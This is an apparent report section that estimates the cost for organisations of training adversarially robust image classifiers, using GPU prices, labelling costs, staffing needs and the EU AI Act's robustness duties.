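The table omits TAME because it requires training. Its prompts go through 100 epochs of adversarial tuning on ImageNet before the first prediction. If those epochs cover the full dataset, they take at least 128 million pairs of forward and backward passes, compared with about 28 million for Waseda and colleagues' two epochs with a ten-step attack.

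The break-even point comes even sooner for a small dataset, because training on it takes little computation. Fifty epochs of fine-tuning on the 1,020 images of Flowers-102, with a ten-step attack, take about as much computation as 1.2 million forward passes. Smoothing with 10,000 copies of each image reaches that total after about 120 predictions, even without counting the denoiser. If someone has already published a robust model that suits the task, no training is needed, so the prediction-time defence requires more computation from the first image.

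## Which organisations are shut out, and by what?

At current rental prices, most organisations can afford the computation needed to make some kind of robust classifier. Making one is harder for organisations that have unusual images, or that have nobody who can tell whether a defence works. How much this matters depends on whether anyone is likely to attack the classifier.

### The price of an hour's computing

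GPU rental prices vary widely and have risen fast this year. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists the H100, a common data-centre GPU, at \$4.50 an hour before tax. The company charged \$3.85 until 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed prepaid reservations at \$4.72 to \$5.19 per H100 in August. An example on the same page, from March 2025, works out at \$3.93. The latest update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) put the AWS price at \$5.97 by October and found rates from \$1.49 to \$6.98 across providers.

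SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise in GPU rental prices to a surge in demand for AI models. Even the six-year-old A100 costs more to rent than it did in January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

The estimates below use \$4.50 an hour. An organisation that can tolerate delays could pay much less, because Nebius rents H100s from \$0.79 an hour on the condition that it may take them back at any time. A training program that saves its weights regularly can resume after an interruption. An organisation that already owns a suitable GPU pays mainly for electricity. An H100 drawing 700 watts costs about 13 cents an hour to run, given the electricity price and cooling overhead that Debenedetti and colleagues assume.

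Where nobody has reported the training time, the estimates also assume that an H100 does $2\times10^{14}$ useful FLOP per second. At that speed, $10^{21}$ FLOP take about 1,400 GPU-hours and cost \$6,250.

Two published figures provide a rough check on the assumed speed. Bartoldson and colleagues equate $10^{30}$ FLOP with 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs, which implies twice that speed. The ten-hour CLIP run by Waseda and colleagues ran at about $6\times10^{13}$ FLOP per second on an A100, and an H100 might be two or three times as fast. The estimates could therefore be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

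### What each option costs

The table prices every GPU-hour as an H100 hour, including those that teams spent on older and cheaper GPUs, so it overstates the cost of the measured runs:

| Option | GPU-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning a prompt for a robust CLIP, 50 classes with 16 images each | under 1 (estimate) | under \$5 |
| Seven-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 (Wong and colleagues) | 1.1 | \$5 |
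| Fine-tuning a backbone on a small dataset, average of all settings (*A Guide to Robust Generalization*) | 6 | \$27 |
| Making CLIP ViT-B/16 robust (Waseda and colleagues) | 10 | \$45 |
| Few-shot backbone with adversarial querying (Goldblum and colleagues) | 44 | \$200 |
| One-step training on ImageNet (Wong and colleagues) | 48 | \$220 |
| Making CLIP ViT-L/14 robust (Waseda and colleagues) | 576 | \$2,600 |
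| Record CIFAR-10 run of 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 1,900 (estimate) | \$8,800 |

An organisation with \$100 and a set of labelled images can fine-tune three backbones, or make its own robust version of CLIP and tune a prompt for it. With \$1,000, it could train a few-shot backbone on its own base classes and repeat the run several times. A run as large as the one that set the CIFAR-10 record would cost about \$10,000, which many small firms could afford.

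That last price excludes the cost of generating the 300 million images. Debenedetti's team also left image generation out of its compute figures, arguing that it takes little compute compared with training and that many runs can share the images. This is reasonable for the million images they used, but less so for 300 million. The best generator in Bartoldson's study takes 20 steps to make each image, and training on an image takes as much computation as 27 forward passes through the classifier. Generation therefore adds noticeably to the price unless a generator step takes far less computation than a forward pass through the classifier.

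Under Bartoldson's formula, going well beyond the record to 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would take roughly $7\times10^{24}$ FLOP and cost about \$44 million. The $10^{30}$ FLOP estimated for human performance would cost about \$6 trillion. No organisation could afford to reach human performance with current methods, so small firms are no worse off than large ones at that level.

### Larger photographs

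CIFAR-10 images are too small for most practical purposes. Repeating the record run on 224-by-224-pixel images would take 49 times as much computation and cost about \$430,000, which would exclude most organisations.

Large photographs can be classified with a more efficient network than the record WideResNet, which takes about 106 billion FLOP for one forward pass on a CIFAR-10 image. Swin-L, the transformer with 62.3% robust accuracy on ImageNet, takes about 70 billion on a full-size photograph, because it cuts the picture into patches at the start and works on far fewer positions. A three-step attack is also enough for robust ImageNet training. Training a Swin-L this way for 300 epochs takes about $2.4\times10^{20}$ FLOP, which would cost around \$1,500 at the assumed speed and perhaps twice as much in practice.

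A robust ImageNet model can therefore cost less to train than the model that holds the CIFAR-10 record. The estimate covers one successful run with known settings, on 1.3 million photographs that others have already collected and labelled.

### Paying for repeated experiments

Research teams spend far more on finding good settings than on training their best model. Bartoldson's team tested eight network sizes with seven versions of its image generators, using three or five dataset sizes for each version. Training every combination would take 232 runs, close to the 238 the team reports, and about $7.6\times10^{21}$ FLOP. That would cost \$47,000 at current prices, more than five times the cost of the record run. The 320 networks in Debenedetti and colleagues' study took more than 10,000 GPU-hours, which would cost at least \$45,000 at the same rate.

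The same is true of fine-tuning. The project behind *A Guide to Robust Generalization* used seven GPU-years, only one of which went to the final results. All seven would cost about \$90,000 at AWS's lowest A100 price in August, \$1.475 an hour, though the team used older GPUs.

An organisation with one dataset needs only a small part of that. If it tries four backbones with two losses and trains each combination three times to see how much the results vary, it needs 24 runs. At six GPU-hours per run, these take 144 GPU-hours and cost about \$650. If it spends another six times that amount on false starts, as the *Guide* team did, the total is about \$4,500.

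An organisation can also use the results of other people's searches. The *Guide* provides the best settings found for every combination of backbone, loss and dataset. It also reports that results from training only the last layer with TRADES predict fairly well which backbones will do best after full fine-tuning, so an organisation can compare many candidates with less computation and fully fine-tune only a few.

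Debenedetti's team trained a small statistical model to predict a network's AutoAttack accuracy from its training settings alone. The model predicted accuracy well for runs outside its training data, but that data came from about 220 networks, all trained on CIFAR-10, so an organisation with different images could not rely on its predictions.

### People who can tell whether it worked

Organisations cannot always reproduce the accuracy published for a training method. Debenedetti's team, which included researchers from ETH Zurich, EPFL and Princeton, fell almost four percentage points short when it tried to reproduce one, and a small firm would probably do worse.

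The CLIP method TGA-ZSR shows that training settings used on one dataset can work poorly on another. Its designers had trained it only on Tiny ImageNet, which is much smaller than full ImageNet. When Waseda and colleagues applied the same settings to the full dataset, the model's robust accuracy on other datasets averaged 10.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255, less than half that of FARE. Its accuracy on clean images was among the highest in the comparison, so anyone who checked only clean accuracy would have missed the problem.

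Someone therefore has to run strong attacks, notice suspicious results and know what to change. If an engineer costs \$100 an hour and needs four weeks, the work costs \$16,000, more than all the computing in the fine-tuning example above and nearly twice the price of the record CIFAR-10 run. Some organisations could not find such a person at a price they can afford.

Surveys suggest that the necessary skills are rare. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations, from small businesses to very large companies, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The sample is small and six years old, and the question covered every kind of attack on machine learning. Still, the sample included large companies, so money alone evidently did not solve the problem.

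### Images that are hard to get

Computing prices hardly matter if an organisation can't get enough images of the right kind. A clinic or a satellite company may have images that look nothing like those in ImageNet, and there may be no large public collection of similar images or good model for generating them. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* names medical imaging and aerospace as fields where this is common.

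Waseda and colleagues' results on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, show how little extra computation can help. These are the accuracies of robust CLIP models on clean images, without training on any EuroSAT pictures:

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 17.0% | 21.7% |
| FARE | 21.9% | 15.3% |
| QT-AFT | 19.2% | 20.0% |

Guessing would give about 10%. The average over the three methods is 19% for both sizes, despite the larger encoder's extra computation.

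A few labelled images helped much more. *Learning What Not to Learn* used 80 of them to tune prompts, which more than doubled robust accuracy on five EuroSAT classes and, by the estimate above, took less than \$5 of computing. The two results are not directly comparable, because choosing among five classes is easier than choosing among ten. But under attack, the untuned prompts were barely better than guessing, which would be right 20% of the time.

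The best-measured small specialist dataset is UC Merced Land Use, a set of 2,100 aerial photographs on which *Guide*'s best classifier passed 80% accuracy in all five tests. *Guide* used 1,428 images for training, 252 for choosing settings and 420 for testing. Fifty epochs of fine-tuning on so few images should take less than an hour on an H100.

This is encouraging for anyone with a couple of thousand labelled images, but aerial photographs are a fairly easy case. They are ordinary colour pictures of buildings, roads and trees, so a backbone trained on everyday photographs has already learned useful features. X-rays and electron-microscope images have much less in common with those photographs. The test set also has only 420 images, so an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. With 200 images, the margin would be between five and six points. An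 organisation that trains on all its images has none left to test whether the classifier is robust.

Labels for specialist images can also cost far more than computing. Suppose that an expert costs \$100 an hour and labels one image a minute:

| Labelled images | Expert hours | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (the EuroSAT prompt) | 1.3 | \$130 |
| 2,100 (Land Use) | 35 | \$3,500 |
| 50,000 (the CIFAR-10 training set) | 833 | \$83,000 |

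At these prices, going from 50,000 to 100,000 images would cost \$83,000 and add about five points of certified accuracy, if accuracy rose at the rate Prach and Lampert measured on CIFAR-10. The extra computing would cost very little.

An organisation with a large archive can avoid much of this expense by labelling a small part of it and letting an ordinary classifier label the rest, as Carmon's group did with photographs. A hospital with years of stored scans is therefore in a much better position than a new clinic. A factory may be in between, since its cameras take thousands of pictures of good parts every day but very few of each defect. Neither money nor an archive helps if the images do not exist, as with a rare disease.

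### Who trains robust models?

Debenedetti and colleagues observed in 2023 that industrial laboratories with large computing budgets often trained the best robust models. Gowal's group at DeepMind is one example. In AI more broadly, *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry models in 2021 were on average 29 times as large as university models.

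But industry does not dominate robust image classification to the same extent. The 2024 CIFAR-10 record came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government lab. Singh, Croce and Hein, who trained several of the published robust ImageNet backbones, worked at the University of Tübingen. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz led AdvXL, which trained a robust transformer with a billion parameters.

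These are all large institutions, but that is weak evidence that small firms are shut out. A company with ten employees has little reason to compete on CIFAR-10, so its absence from the RobustBench leaderboard doesn't show that it lacks the money, staff or images to train a robust model.

### What the law asks

In the European Union, some organisations will soon have a legal duty to consider adversarial examples. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model fail, explicitly including adversarial examples. The high-risk category covers specified sensitive uses, such as recruitment and border control, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. A classifier that sorts aerial photographs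 by land use would usually fall outside it.

The article requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. It does not require adversarial training, and it sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. A provider might therefore comply by restricting who can submit images, or by having a person check suspicious cases. It is still unclear how strictly regulators will interpret "appropriate".

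Providers also have more time than the original Act gave them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Small firms get some relief but are not exempt from Article 15. They may submit simpler technical documentation, and the smallest may run a simpler quality-management system. The Act limits fines for breaking the high-risk rules to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized firms the limit is whichever is lower. A firm with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €60,000. Most of the options in the price table cost less than that, so a small provider would find it hard to argue that it couldn't afford the computing, and could more plausibly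 argue that it had too few images.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers non-binding guidance. Its 2025 taxonomy of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, recognises adversarial training as a defence but warns that it requires extra computation and usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### Organisations that may not need a robust classifier

To carry out an attack within a small perturbation budget, the attacker must change the exact pixel values that reach the classifier. Outsiders can't easily do this to a clinic that analyses images from its own scanner. An attacker who had broken into the clinic's computers could alter the diagnosis directly, so the clinic would do better to spend its money on protecting those computers. A factory camera is in a similar position. The risk is much greater when strangers upload the images and gain from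 a wrong answer, as with insurance claims, identity checks or content moderation.

Firms seem to take the risk of attack into account. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that organisations had more defences in place if they had faced threats or thought themselves likely targets. This suggests that some firms without defences chose this deliberately, though others may have misjudged the risk.

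A robust classifier can be the worse choice for an organisation without attackers, because it is less accurate on clean images. A clinic that accepted a loss like the 7.6 points in Bunzel's comparison would misdiagnose more patients every day to guard against an attack that might never happen.

Published weights help many of the organisations that do face attackers. Making the larger CLIP encoder robust costs about \$2,600, or \$26 per organisation if 100 download the result. They still have to test the model on their own images, and they benefit most when those images resemble everyday photographs. An insurer that checks photographs of damaged cars can therefore start from published weights. A company that accepts unusual scans from the public needs the same protection, but may have no suitable model to start from and too few images to train or test its own.
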